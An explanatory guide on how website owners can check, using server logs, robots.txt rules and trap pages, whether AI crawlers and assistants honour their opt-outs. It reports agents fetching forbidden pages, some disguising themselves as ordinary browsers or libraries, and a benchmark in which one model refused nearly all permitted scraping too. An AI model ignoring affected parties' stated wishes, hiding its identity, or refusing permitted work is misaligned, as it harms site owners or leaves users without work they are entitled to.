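# How an affected party can check whether an AI agent respected its wishes

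## What affected parties ask of AI agents, and what they can see

AI companies send several kinds of automated visitors to websites. Crawlers fetch pages to collect text for training models or for search indexes. Chatbots look up pages while they answer a question, and browsing agents operate a web browser to carry out a task such as booking a table. These visitors usually work for a company or user other than the site's owner. The owner is an *affected party*, someone whose stated wishes an agent should respect even though it works for someone else. A *declaration* is a published statement of those wishes, such as a file of rules for crawlers or a page of terms of use. To check whether an agent complied, an affected party has to rely largely on what it can see from outside. The fuller records are held by the *provider*, the company that develops or hosts the AI model, and by the *operator*,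 the person or organisation that deploys a particular agent.

For example, a local newspaper might keep forty years of articles in an online archive. The editor wants readers to find the archive but doesn't want AI companies to use it, and adds a rule saying so to the site. Two months later, a reader forwards a chatbot's answer that closely retells an article from 1998. Did the company behind the chatbot obey the rule?

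### Four things that compliance can mean

"Obeying" a rule could mean reading it, not fetching the forbidden pages, not keeping them, or not using them. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a crawler that never opened the rules may have stayed out of the archive by chance, and a search crawler allowed to fetch an article may have passed its copy on to a training set.

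The editor can check the server log, a web server's record of requests, for signs that a crawler read the site's rules. Crawlers look for these rules in a file called robots.txt, and a request for that file shows that the visitor downloaded it. OpenAI may add a marker to the name its crawlers give when they fetch the file, so owners can spot these requests even in logs that leave out page addresses. Only the provider knows whether the software that picks the pages then took the rules into account. A missing request proves little, since a crawler can rely on a copy it downloaded earlier.

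A low share of requests for robots.txt is also weak evidence that crawlers neglect the file. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a count by the firm ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% of those were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for the average property, and a handful of crawlers could keep their copies of the rules up to date with far fewer.

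The editor can see fetching most clearly, because the newspaper's own server normally logs every page it delivers. A log entry for a forbidden page is good evidence that some visitor fetched it, but it may not show who the visitor was. Some bots announce themselves and others try to hide what they are doing, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). An empty log is weaker evidence that a provider did not obtain an article, because the provider can get the text without visiting the newspaper's site. It can buy it from a company that scrapes websites, or take it from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

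When an AI agent keeps a page, the copy is stored on the provider's machines, and the provider can tell from its storage records whether it kept the page. A search crawler has to store something to build an index. An assistant may hold a page for the few seconds it needs to write an answer, or for months. With a browsing agent, the operator may also hold copies in screenshots or task histories.

The editor probably cares most about how the company uses the pages, which is also the hardest thing to see. The only outward sign is the model's output, such as the retold article, and the model may have learned that story from a quotation on another site. The log doesn't show how the pages are used. If a site allows both OpenAI's search crawler and its training crawler, the company may use the results of one crawl for both purposes. If the site allows search and forbids training, the search crawler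 still brings the pages to OpenAI's servers, and the editor has to trust the company to leave them out of the training data.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, then at Nexor, proposed robots.txt in February 1994, when server overload was the main worry about crawlers. Most crawler operators of the time adopted it within months. It became a formal specification only in September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9309. The file sits at the root of a website and is advisory, so crawlers can ignore it.

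The newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler follows only the group of lines that names it, or the group with the asterisk if none does. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so the editor could open a single year by adding `Allow: /archive/1998/`. Under this file, GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) and ChatGPT-User (which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT) should both stay out of the archive.

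The file also has effects that the editor may not expect. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, has no group of its own here, so it follows the asterisk group and is allowed to take the whole archive. This would go against the editor's wishes without breaking any rule in the file. *aipref update* explains that lists of names tend to develop such gaps, because a new crawler gets only the default instructions until the site's operator learns about it. GPTBot does have its own group, so it is allowed to fetch /drafts/. If the archive moves to a subdomain, it needs a separate robots.txt there.

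If a server answers a request for robots.txt with an error code in the 400s, such as 403 ("forbidden") or 404 ("not found"), the file counts as unavailable under RFC 9309, and a crawler that follows the standard treats the site as having no restrictions. A newspaper whose firewall blocks unknown bots can cancel its own declaration in this way. In its study of 10,000 popular websites, *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), AnswerIndex at first counted 715 sites that did not serve the file as blocking every AI agent. After it corrected this, the share of sites counted as disallowing GPTBot fell from 25.2% to 16.8%.

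### Newer declarations

Koster designed robots.txt to control access, but many site owners now want to control how their content is used. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, has defined Content Signals, a robots.txt line where an owner can say yes or no to search, input for AI answers, and AI training. Really Simple Licensing, a format from 2025, lets publishers put licence terms in robots.txt. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is drafting a common vocabulary for such statements, and a companion IETF draft would let a site attach them through robots.txt or a header that the server sends with the content. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

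This variety complicates any accusation that an agent ignored a preference. Keller and Thomson (2026) point out in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* that a recipient processes only the methods it has implemented, so it will miss a preference sent by any other method. They also state that their specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference.

The newest declaration covers training alone. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared opt-out, and Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the specification, submitted it to the IETF group the same day. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, leaves the grammar of robots.txt unchanged and puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler normally stands. The newspaper would write:

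```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /archive/
```

Sasson (2026) warned in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an asterisk group never matches this name, so none of a site's existing rules count as a shared training preference. The editor has to add the new lines.

The proposal has no official status at the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the working group had not yet considered this one in early November, when Cooper (2026) described the process in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Cooper thinks support from the four largest search and AI providers might still make it a de facto standard.

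Microsoft will honour the new preferences from 1 February 2027 (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Google intends to begin in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives no date beyond "the coming months". Anthropic was rolling out support by 10 November but also gave no date. Meta has made no commitment. Before its start date, a company could train on the archive without breaking its promise about the token, though it might break an older rule that names its crawler.

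Some publishers used the page directives NoArchive and NoCache to opt their pages out of AI use at Microsoft. Those opt-outs will lapse on 1 March 2027 unless the publishers set the new preferences.

The token will also have slightly different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat it as a block on Google-Extended, its existing AI control, unless the site names Google-Extended explicitly, according to a company post quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Blocking Google-Extended also keeps the site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. The token itself does not cover such answers, and Microsoft offers a separate setting for them.

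Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing", Abu-Fadel reported, because the companies have not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. Compliance is also hard to check. A log can record a visit from GPTBot, but no visitor uses the name `__usage_ai-training`, so a log cannot show a breach of that token. Evidence would have to come from the trained model or from the provider.

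### Kinds of visitor, and the dispute over user-triggered fetches

Training crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect text that may go into a model. Search crawlers such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot gather pages so that a chatbot can find and link to them. A *user-triggered fetch* happens when an assistant requests a page because someone asked a question or pasted a link; ChatGPT-User and Claude-User make these requests. Browsing agents load pages, click and type. An agent that runs in the user's own browser looks much like that browser in a log, unless it signs its requests. Manic, in *The AI User-Agent Landscape in 2026*, divides AI user agents more finely, into at least five categories.

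Site owners disallow training and data-collection crawlers more often than search or user-triggered agents. Among sites with a readable robots.txt in the AnswerIndex survey, between 14.3% and 17.8% disallowed each training or data-collection crawler, and at most 9.8% disallowed any one search or user-triggered agent.

Providers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a fetch that a user triggers. OpenAI tells site owners in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits. The company removed earlier language about compliance, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic states that its bots honour robots.txt, and an owner who disallows Claude-User stops Anthropic's system from retrieving the site's content for a user's query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's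 *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*. The same two lines in the newspaper's file can therefore keep out one company's assistant but not the other's. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, August 2026) reports data showing that ChatGPT's bot reached sites that had disallowed it.

OpenAI's position has some logic, since people who open a page in a browser have never had to consult robots.txt, and an assistant that opens one page at a user's request is doing a similar job. Publishers who disallow ChatGPT-User in robots.txt evidently expect the rule to be followed. They can answer that the user often doesn't name a page, so the assistant picks the article, OpenAI's servers receive it, and the user may get the substance of the story without visiting the newspaper's site. This argument is strong for open questions, such as "what happened in the 1998 flood?", but much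 weaker when the user has pasted the article's address.

Keller and Thomson define "AI use" as giving a generative model input that the user did not provide directly, but the IETF group has not yet reached consensus on the section containing this definition. The definition excludes text that a user pastes into a chat and seems to include a page that the assistant finds itself. They list as an open issue whether pasting a link counts as providing the linked content.

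Suppose the newspaper's log contains 300 requests from ChatGPT-User for archive pages. The publisher would count all 300 as violations, while OpenAI might count none. Because the documentation uses the word "may", the editor cannot tell from it when the company considers itself bound. Any figure for how often AI agents disobey robots.txt therefore depends on which interpretation the people who calculated it chose.

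### What one line of a log contains

One of those requests could look like this in the log, with an invented address and network number:

```
2026-12-02T14:07:31Z 203.0.113.24 AS64500 "GET /archive/1998/flood.html" 200 "compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0"
```

| Field | In the example | What the editor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | Whether the visit came after the rule. OpenAI's search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file. |
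| Address | 203.0.113.24 | Where the server sent the page. It may belong to an intermediary. |
| ASN | AS64500 | The number of the network behind the address, which usually reveals the hosting company or internet provider. Many logs omit it, and the editor then looks it up from the address. |
| Page | /archive/1998/flood.html | What the visitor asked for, to compare with the Disallow lines. |
| Status code | 200 | The server delivered the page. A 403 would mean that it refused. |
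| User-agent string | ChatGPT-User/1.0 | The name the visitor gave for itself. Anyone can write anything here. |

OpenAI publishes the addresses that each of its bots uses, so the editor can compare the address with the list for ChatGPT-User. If it matches, the request probably came from OpenAI. Otherwise, someone else probably used the bot's name. Even a confirmed log line shows only that the article was fetched, not what happened to it afterwards. Status code 304 is a partial exception. A server sends it when a visitor checks whether a page has changed since an earlier visit and it hasn't. A visitor normally checks this because it still has a copy.

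### Affected parties without a website to guard

A researcher who wants only human respondents to an online survey has less to go on than the editor. The researcher states this wish in a sentence on the consent page, addressed to people, and robots.txt doesn't help because the survey has to open in any participant's browser. If a participant hands the questionnaire to a browsing agent, the agent may connect from a home address with an ordinary browser name, so the log entry looks normal. As in the editor's case, the agent does nothing wrong by fetching the page. It breaches the researcher's request when it submits answers. The researcher can examine those answers and how long each took. Only the participant, the operator or the provider could find out whether the agent processed the sentence on the consent page and carried on regardless.

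## Server logs as evidence of compliance

Most site owners already have server logs, so they usually check them first. A single request for a forbidden page may come from an impostor, or from a crawler with an outdated copy of the rules. Thousands of requests can show a pattern, if the owner knows which rules applied when each request arrived.

### An experiment at Duke University

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites at Duke University, covering about 3.9 million requests and 130 bots that identified themselves by name. The researchers also tested four increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, leaving each in place for two weeks. An ordinary log doesn't show whether a crawler avoided pages because they were banned or because it had no use for them. Comparing its behaviour before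 and after a rule change makes it easier to tell.

The first version served as a baseline. The second specified a 30-second wait between requests, and the third limited which pages bots could fetch. The fourth closed the whole site to all crawlers except those it named, including Googlebot. The researchers calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1 for each of the three stricter versions.

| Rule | Compliance ratio |
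|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds | Waits of at least 30 seconds, divided by all waits between one request and the next |
| Fetch only certain pages | Requests for permitted pages, divided by all requests |
| Fetch nothing | Requests for robots.txt itself, divided by all requests |

The last ratio counts requests for robots.txt as obedient because a bot has to fetch that file to learn about the ban.

Suppose a crawler makes seven requests, with waits of 40, 35, 10, 5, 60 and 31 seconds between them. Four of the six waits last at least 30 seconds, so the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. The seven requests took 181 seconds, and a fully compliant crawler sending one every 30 seconds could have made just as many in that time. The ratio measures how evenly a bot spaces its requests, so a bot with a middling score may put no more load on the server than a compliant one.

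Under the full ban, a crawler that makes 20 requests, one of them for robots.txt, scores 1/20, or 0.05.

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. SEO crawlers, which gather data on how sites rank in search results, complied most often, and search engine crawlers were among those that complied least. AI assistants (such as ChatGPT-User) and scrapers that collect training data (including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ByteDance's Bytespider) fell in between. A single bot can behave quite differently from its category as a whole.

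Kim and colleagues also recorded whether each bot's operator promises to respect robots.txt, and for PerplexityBot they entered "No". Perplexity now says it respects the file and uses only outside companies that do the same, according to Press Gazette. It makes an exception for Perplexity-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question. A publisher who wants to check whether Perplexity kept its promise therefore has to see whether the log entry names PerplexityBot or Perplexity-User.

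Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. Long gaps between checks are better evidence of neglect than the low share of requests for robots.txt that ScalePost counted, because under RFC 9309 a crawler should not normally use a cached copy for more than 24 hours.

### How a bot can score well without obeying

A crawler that never reads robots.txt can still score differently on the three ratios, which weakens the finding that bots obey strict rules less. Such a crawler might request one page a minute, spread evenly over the site. It would score 1 on the waiting rule, 0.5 under a file that permits half the pages, and 0 under the full ban, even though its behaviour never changed.

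The baseline version compares the share of a bot's requests that were for permitted pages in the two weeks before the rule existed with the share afterward. If the share rises from 0.5 to 0.9 once the rule is in place, the bot probably read the file containing the rule. If it was 0.9 all along, the score gives the owner almost no evidence that the bot obeyed the rule.

Applebot, Apple's crawler, may have scored high on the waiting rule largely by chance. It scored 0.841, but Apple states in its documentation that Applebot does not follow crawl-delay, the line in robots.txt used to request a wait. Apple added that statement in a later revision of the page, as Search Engine Roundtable noted, so it doesn't prove how the crawler worked during the experiment.

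A crawler could easily get such a score by chance, though. If it makes requests at random moments, with an average wait of *m* seconds, the probability that any one wait lasts at least 30 seconds is e^(−30/*m*). For *m* = 173, this is 0.84, so a crawler that made about 500 requests a day at random would match Applebot's score with no rule in force. Real crawlers often send requests in bursts, so this model is rough, but a crawler that makes few requests clearly gets a high score even if it ignores the rule. Crawl-delay is also not part of RFC 9309, so a crawler can ignore it and still follow the standard.

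A bot that visited only once had no waits to measure, and the researchers counted it as compliant. This favours bots that seldom visit. The scoring could also favour a company that spreads its requests over many addresses, if the analyst scores each address separately. Suppose one machine makes requests at 0, 40 and 80 seconds, and another from the same company makes them at 20, 60 and 100 seconds. Each machine waits 40 seconds between requests and scores 1, but together they send a request every 20 seconds and score 0.

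The researchers also ran the versions one after another, so anything else that changed in the same weeks could have affected the results. A provider might have started a new crawl, or the university might have published pages that attracted more bots. Randomly assigning the versions to many similar sites would have solved this, but most sites get too few visits from any one bot to give a reliable ratio. The researchers could instead have switched one site between versions in random order, but crawlers take time to detect each switch.

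Even if each version of robots.txt stays up for two weeks, a bot that reads the file once a week could spend up to half of that time following the previous version. If it made the same number of requests each day, it could score as low as 0.5 on a new ban while obeying every version it had read. For a crawler that refreshes its copy within 24 hours, the lag affects at most one day in fourteen. A site owner may fairly object to a bot that reads the rules too rarely, but that is a different fault from ignoring a ban it has read.

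### Why Applebot did so badly under the full ban

Under the full ban, Applebot, Apple's crawler, scored 0.043. About one request in 23 was for robots.txt, and the rest were for pages that the file disallowed for every bot it did not name. On the face of it, Applebot ignored the ban almost completely.

The file's exception for Googlebot probably explains this. In simplified form, such a file looks like this:

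```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow:

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The empty `Disallow` line lets Googlebot fetch everything. Applebot has no group of its own, so under RFC 9309 it should follow the asterisk group and stay out. But under Apple's rule, Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot if a file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, so here it can fetch everything too.

Apple's explanation predates the study, since a copy of Apple's page from April 2024 already contains the rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Unique* quotes John Mueller of Google describing it on Google+, which Google closed to the public in 2019. Packet Storm's *Applebot*, a security advisory, reports a problem with this same combination of allowing Googlebot and banning all other crawlers.

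The score correctly measures compliance with the standard, and Apple's crawler did fetch pages that the file disallowed. But the score is poor evidence that Applebot ignored the file, because the crawler kept requesting robots.txt and seems to have followed Apple's published interpretation of it. The newspaper editor would have the same problem with a file that allowed Googlebot and disallowed all other bots. Adding a group that names Applebot would fix this.

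Mueller knew of no other crawler that borrows Googlebot's rules, so this practice probably doesn't explain other bots' low scores. Still, an owner should read a bot's documentation before accusing its operator.

### False names

An impostor that calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI appear responsible for whatever it does. Kim and colleagues found that such impostors could explain some of the violations attributed to bots that otherwise obeyed the rules. If a crawler makes 950 requests that all comply, and an impostor makes 50 forbidden ones under the same name, the score recorded for that name falls from 1 to 0.95.

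For some bots, a site owner can check whether the name in the log is genuine. Apple describes how to do this for Applebot with two lookups in the domain name system (DNS). The owner first looks up the name assigned to the address in the log. For 17.58.101.179, that name ends in applebot.apple.com. The owner then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can give it any name, but only Apple decides which addresses its own names point to. Apple also publishes a list of Applebot's addresses.

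Researchers often work with logs that hide full IP addresses to protect visitors' privacy. They can still use the network number as a rougher check of a bot's identity. If nearly all of a bot's requests come from one network, the few that come from elsewhere look suspicious. This check works well for a company that runs its own network, but badly for a bot on a rented cloud server, because an impostor can rent a server from the same cloud.

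Scrapers that impersonate a permitted crawler can also make compliance look better than it is. If a site's robots.txt file allows Googlebot, other scrapers have a reason to identify themselves as Googlebot, and their requests will look permitted in the logs unless the site owner checks the IP addresses.

### The industry's figures for 2025 and 2026

The newest figures come from companies that sell ways to manage bots. TollBit, which reports on bot traffic to publishers' sites, sells publishers a paywall for bots and arranges licensed access for AI companies, according to the page for its *State of the Bots* (2026). It gains customers when publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough. Known Agents has roughly the opposite interest, since one of its products writes robots.txt files automatically. Its *Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 websites and reports that bots follow robots.txt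 rules 98.5% of the time.

TollBit's early figures come from TollBit (2025), and its late-2025 figures come from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Southern first reported the 2026 figures, and PPC Land (2026) gives them in more detail.

| Period | TollBit's figure | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.3% bypassed robots.txt | Requests by AI bots | TollBit |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% bypassed it | Requests by AI bots | TollBit |
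| Last quarter of 2025 | 30% bypassed it | Page scrapes by AI bots | Digiday |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 42% reached sites that had blocked the bot | Page scrapes by ChatGPT-User | Digiday |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% reached forbidden pages | Identified AI page fetchers, on European sites | PPC Land |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly half received forbidden visits | European sites that named ChatGPT-User in robots.txt | PPC Land |

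The 30% and 15% figures measure different things, so the apparent fall does not mean that bots became more compliant. The 30% is a share of requests by all kinds of AI bot, while the 15% is a share of page fetchers, the bots that fetch pages when a user triggers them, and covers only Europe. The figure of nearly half is a share of websites, and one forbidden request in six months could put a site in that half.

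The rise from 3.3% to 30% is also hard to interpret, because the share of bypasses can grow when more sites disallow a bot, even if the bot behaves the same way. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and makes 1,000 requests, spread evenly over 100 sites. If 10 of the sites disallow it, 100 of its requests, or 10%, count as bypasses. If another 30 sites add the rule, the figure rises to 40%. Publishers were becoming more restrictive. TollBit reports that 336% more sites were blocking or redirecting AI bots than a year earlier, though it measured this from the servers' responses and not from robots.txt.

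The mix of bots was also changing. Between the second and last quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15%, while visits by bots that fetch pages for live answers, such as ChatGPT-User, rose by around 33%, according to Digiday. Some providers exempt this kind of traffic from robots.txt, so its growth could explain part of the rise.

TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This treats all companies alike, but it mixes broken promises with visits the operator never promised to avoid. A request would count even if the server refused to send the page.

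OpenAI removed the language about compliance from its ChatGPT-User documentation on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land. About 75% of the fourth quarter had passed by then, so many of the visits behind the 42% figure probably took place before the change. Publishers have a better case about those visits than about later ones.

A bot can also have a clean record because few sites have banned it. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that a bot can't violate a ban that doesn't exist, so a low count of bypasses in Europe would be weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

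TollBit's figures and the 98.5% compliance rate from Known Agents can both be right, because Known Agents counts bots of every kind. Search engine and SEO crawlers together make up over 40% of the activity, while ChatGPT-User accounts for 3.3%. If 42% of ChatGPT-User's visits broke a rule, the overall compliance rate would fall by only 1.4 percentage points, which is within the 1.5% of cases where bots did not comply.

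TollBit's broader figure is harder to reconcile with the one from Known Agents. AI-related bots account for 28% of bot traffic at Known Agents, so if 30% of their visits broke a rule, overall compliance could be no higher than about 92%. Differences between the two companies' customers may explain much of the gap, since publishers who want to charge AI companies are more likely to ban their bots. The high figure from Known Agents also offers little reassurance to a publisher worried about one particular assistant.

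Bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages that Cloudflare handled in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, but its data doesn't cover the whole web. The figure also includes search engines and other bots that site owners welcome, so it doesn't show how often bots disobey owners' wishes.

In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare calls its own enforcement "far more effective" than voluntary standards like robots.txt. Cloudflare has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools that block bots, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in the independent study *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, also found that blocking at the network level gives stronger protection against AI crawlers.

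A website's server log may not record every request from an AI agent. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service. It stops these requests before they reach the website's own server, so if the newspaper used this service, the editor would have to look for them in Cloudflare's records. Successful visits can also be missing from the server log, because services of this kind often deliver a stored copy of a page without contacting the original server.

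### Coding agents on a documentation site

Programmers increasingly let AI coding agents look up technical documentation for them. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) tested what these visits look like from the website's side. The test used a small documentation site built for the purpose, and gave nine coding agents and six AI assistants the same prompt to fetch the documentation from its address. Each tool behaved the same way in all three of its trials, which took place in February and March 2026.

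Only two of the fifteen tools, the assistants Claude and MistralAI, requested robots.txt. None of the coding agents did. Most of the coding agents fetched only the page in the prompt, so their providers could argue that the user had chosen that page. This argument is weaker for Junie, which went on to fetch several pages in a row, and for Cline, which searched for files describing the site's programming interface.

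Borysenko measured whether the tools read the site's rules. Checking whether they obey them would take a different test. The site's robots.txt closed only the path /guide, and the prompt pointed to a page open to everyone, so the results don't show that any tool broke a rule. Three trials on one purpose-built site also can't show how the tools behave on a large commercial site whose operator tries to keep bots out.

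Claude's visits show how a log can be misleading. Claude requested robots.txt and the page in parallel, from two different addresses. An owner who sorts the log by address would see two visitors, and the one that took the page would appear not to have read the rules. Because the requests were parallel, the server could also have delivered the page before Claude had processed robots.txt. If the page had been off limits, the log might have shown a forbidden fetch even if Claude then discarded the page.

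The coding agents' names are a bigger obstacle. Of the nine, only Aider put its own name in the user-agent string. The others mostly sent the name of the software library or browser that made the request:

| Coding agent | Name in the log |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | axios/1.8.4 |
| Cline, Junie | curl/8.4.0 |
| Cursor | got |
| Windsurf | colly |
| Antigravity | Go-http-client/2.0 |
| OpenCode | An ordinary Chrome browser |
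| GitHub Copilot | The VS Code editor, with Chrome |

Programmers use axios, curl and similar tools for many purposes unrelated to AI. A site owner who counts visits from Anthropic by searching for "Claude" would find the assistant but miss Claude Code, and a rule addressed to Claude-User would not match Claude Code's name either. The assistants were easier to recognise, though Gemini appeared only as "Google".

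### Visitors that do not name themselves

A compliance rate for named bots excludes all other bots. Kim and colleagues compared 130 bots that had all declared themselves, and TollBit's 15% covers only page fetchers that it could identify. Such rates describe operators who are willing to be recognised, and these operators are probably more careful than the rest.

Many of the AI visitors that logs fail to identify use real browsers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that Perplexity's browser Comet and scraping services such as Firecrawl appear in logs as Chrome. They load the advertisements on a page and can solve the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. TollBit has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such visitors, but OpenCode also looked like Chrome in Borysenko's test.

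HUMAN Security, quoted by Fortune, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, compared with 597% for scrapers. The 7,851% figure probably reflects a very small starting point, and it can only include agents that the firm detected.

Other unnamed visitors are scrapers run by companies that collect pages and resell them. Major British newspaper publishers told Press Gazette that these third-party scrapers are a growing problem. Press Gazette used third-party crawler software in its own tests to get into paywalled news sites, including the *Financial Times*.

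A site's log can show better compliance while the site's situation gets worse, because an AI company can replace its named crawler with a source the log doesn't identify. Suppose the crawler takes 1,000 forbidden articles from a newspaper in one month. The editor complains, the crawler stops, and the company buys the same articles from a scraper that looks like Chrome. The log now shows perfect compliance by the named crawler and 1,000 more page views that seem to come from readers.

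## Trap pages and rules set as tests

A *trap page* is a page set up only to test whether visitors obey a rule against visiting it. Owners can rarely tell from an ordinary log how a visitor found a page, but they control how anyone could learn a trap page's address. A single request for a trap page can therefore be better evidence than thousands of ordinary log lines. Some traps can even identify visitors that present themselves as the Chrome browser.

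### How to build a trap

Suppose the newspaper editor wants to test one assistant. The editor first picks an address that nobody could guess and that no page links to. A file name of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a visitor trying a thousand a second would need nearly 300 million years on average to find the right one. Next, the editor adds a rule to robots.txt that forbids the page. Because anyone can read robots.txt, the rule should close the folder without naming the page:

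```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /t7/
```

The editor puts a second page, the permitted twin, with the same layout and an equally random name, in a folder that is open to everyone. Each page contains a canary, a unique piece of content such as an invented reference number. (A site can also serve a different canary to each visitor to trace copies later.) The editor then pastes each address into a fresh chat and asks for a summary and the reference number. The log shows whether the server delivered the page, and a correct number in the answer proves that someone or something read it.

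| Permitted page | Forbidden page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched | Not fetched | The assistant obeyed the rule. |
| Fetched | Fetched | The rule did not stop the assistant. |
| Not fetched | Not fetched | The assistant cannot open pages, a firewall stopped it, or it refuses such requests in general. |
| Not fetched | Fetched | Something went wrong, and the editor should repeat the test. |

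If a test includes only prohibited cases, an assistant that refuses everything would look obedient. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gave six AI models a web-fetching tool and asked them to scrape the landing pages of popular websites. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore each site's rules, the model declined to scrape 99.7% of the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, but also 98.5% of the 269 sites that don't.

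Compliance also depends heavily on the wording of the request. Claude almost never complied with a prohibition when the prompt simply asked it to scrape the page, but it complied in 85.9% of cases when the prompt included the site's rules and a strong legal warning. A trap therefore tests an assistant's response to one particular request, and the editor doesn't know what requests other people type.

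ScrapeBench also shows that a request for robots.txt is poor evidence that an agent obeyed the rules. When the prompt linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time but complied only 14.2% of the time. Part of the reason is that 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, so an agent that followed only robots.txt could have scored at most 37%. A trap with a single rule, placed in robots.txt, avoids this ambiguity.

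### How the visitor finds the page

A crawler has to find a test page by itself, because the site's owner can't paste the address into a chat window for it. What a visit shows therefore depends on where the crawler could have found the address.

| Where the address appears | What a visit suggests | What the trap misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the robots.txt ban | The visitor read the file and disregarded it. | Crawlers that never open the file |
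| In a link on an ordinary page | The visitor disregarded the ban or never read it. | Crawlers that never find the link |
| In a chat with one assistant | The assistant, or a service working for it, fetched a forbidden page. | The same company's training and search crawlers |

If the editor writes `Disallow: /archive/minutes-1998.html` in robots.txt and mentions that page nowhere else, a visitor that requests it almost certainly got the address from that file. The visitor could be an AI crawler, but curious people and security scanners also look in robots.txt for pages that owners want to hide, and Common Crawl keeps old copies of these files. If nobody requests the page, the editor learns little about crawlers in general, because a crawler that never opens robots.txt won't learn that the page exists.

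### Two closed websites

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and linked to them from pages they controlled, such as personal homepages. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to bar all crawlers from the whole site. The other barred AI crawlers from the whole site by listing each one by name. With both versions, the researchers could detect a crawler that obeys only rules that name it. They then waited six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

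Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven followed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Applebot. Applebot's result fits the explanation for its very low score at Duke, since neither of these robots.txt files made an exception for Googlebot. Bytespider downloaded robots.txt and fetched forbidden pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once, from a genuine OpenAI address, and didn't request robots.txt. The researchers had not prompted that visit and could not explain it. The sites had public links, so a stranger may have asked ChatGPT about one of them.

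Twelve of the 21 working AI crawlers on the study's list never appeared. Their absence isn't evidence that they obey a site's rules, because a crawler that doesn't find the site can't break them.

In November 2024 the team also prompted assistants to visit the site. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each requested robots.txt and stopped when they found the ban. The test had no matching page that the assistants were allowed to visit, but their robots.txt requests partly make up for this by showing that they could reach the server.

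ChatGPT also offers apps from outside developers, some of which fetch pages through the developer's own servers. Liu and colleagues tried the top 5,000 apps on a popular list and grouped those that shared an address or a domain, which left 23 separate crawlers. Only one fetched robots.txt and respected it. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it fetch the file incorrectly. Someone using ChatGPT could therefore get a forbidden page through an app, even though OpenAI's own fetcher would not have fetched it. A site owner who traced the visit to ChatGPT might then blame OpenAI for a request that came from the app developer's server.

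### Twelve assistants with two pages each

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a well-designed trap-page test from 2026. The testers gave each of twelve assistants its own permitted page and its own forbidden page on a small website, all at secret addresses. They pasted in each address by hand and asked for a summary and the page's reference number.

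Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page. The other nine did: Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi. OpenAI and Perplexity both reserve the right to disregard robots.txt when a user triggers the fetch, so their assistants complied here even though the companies don't promise it.

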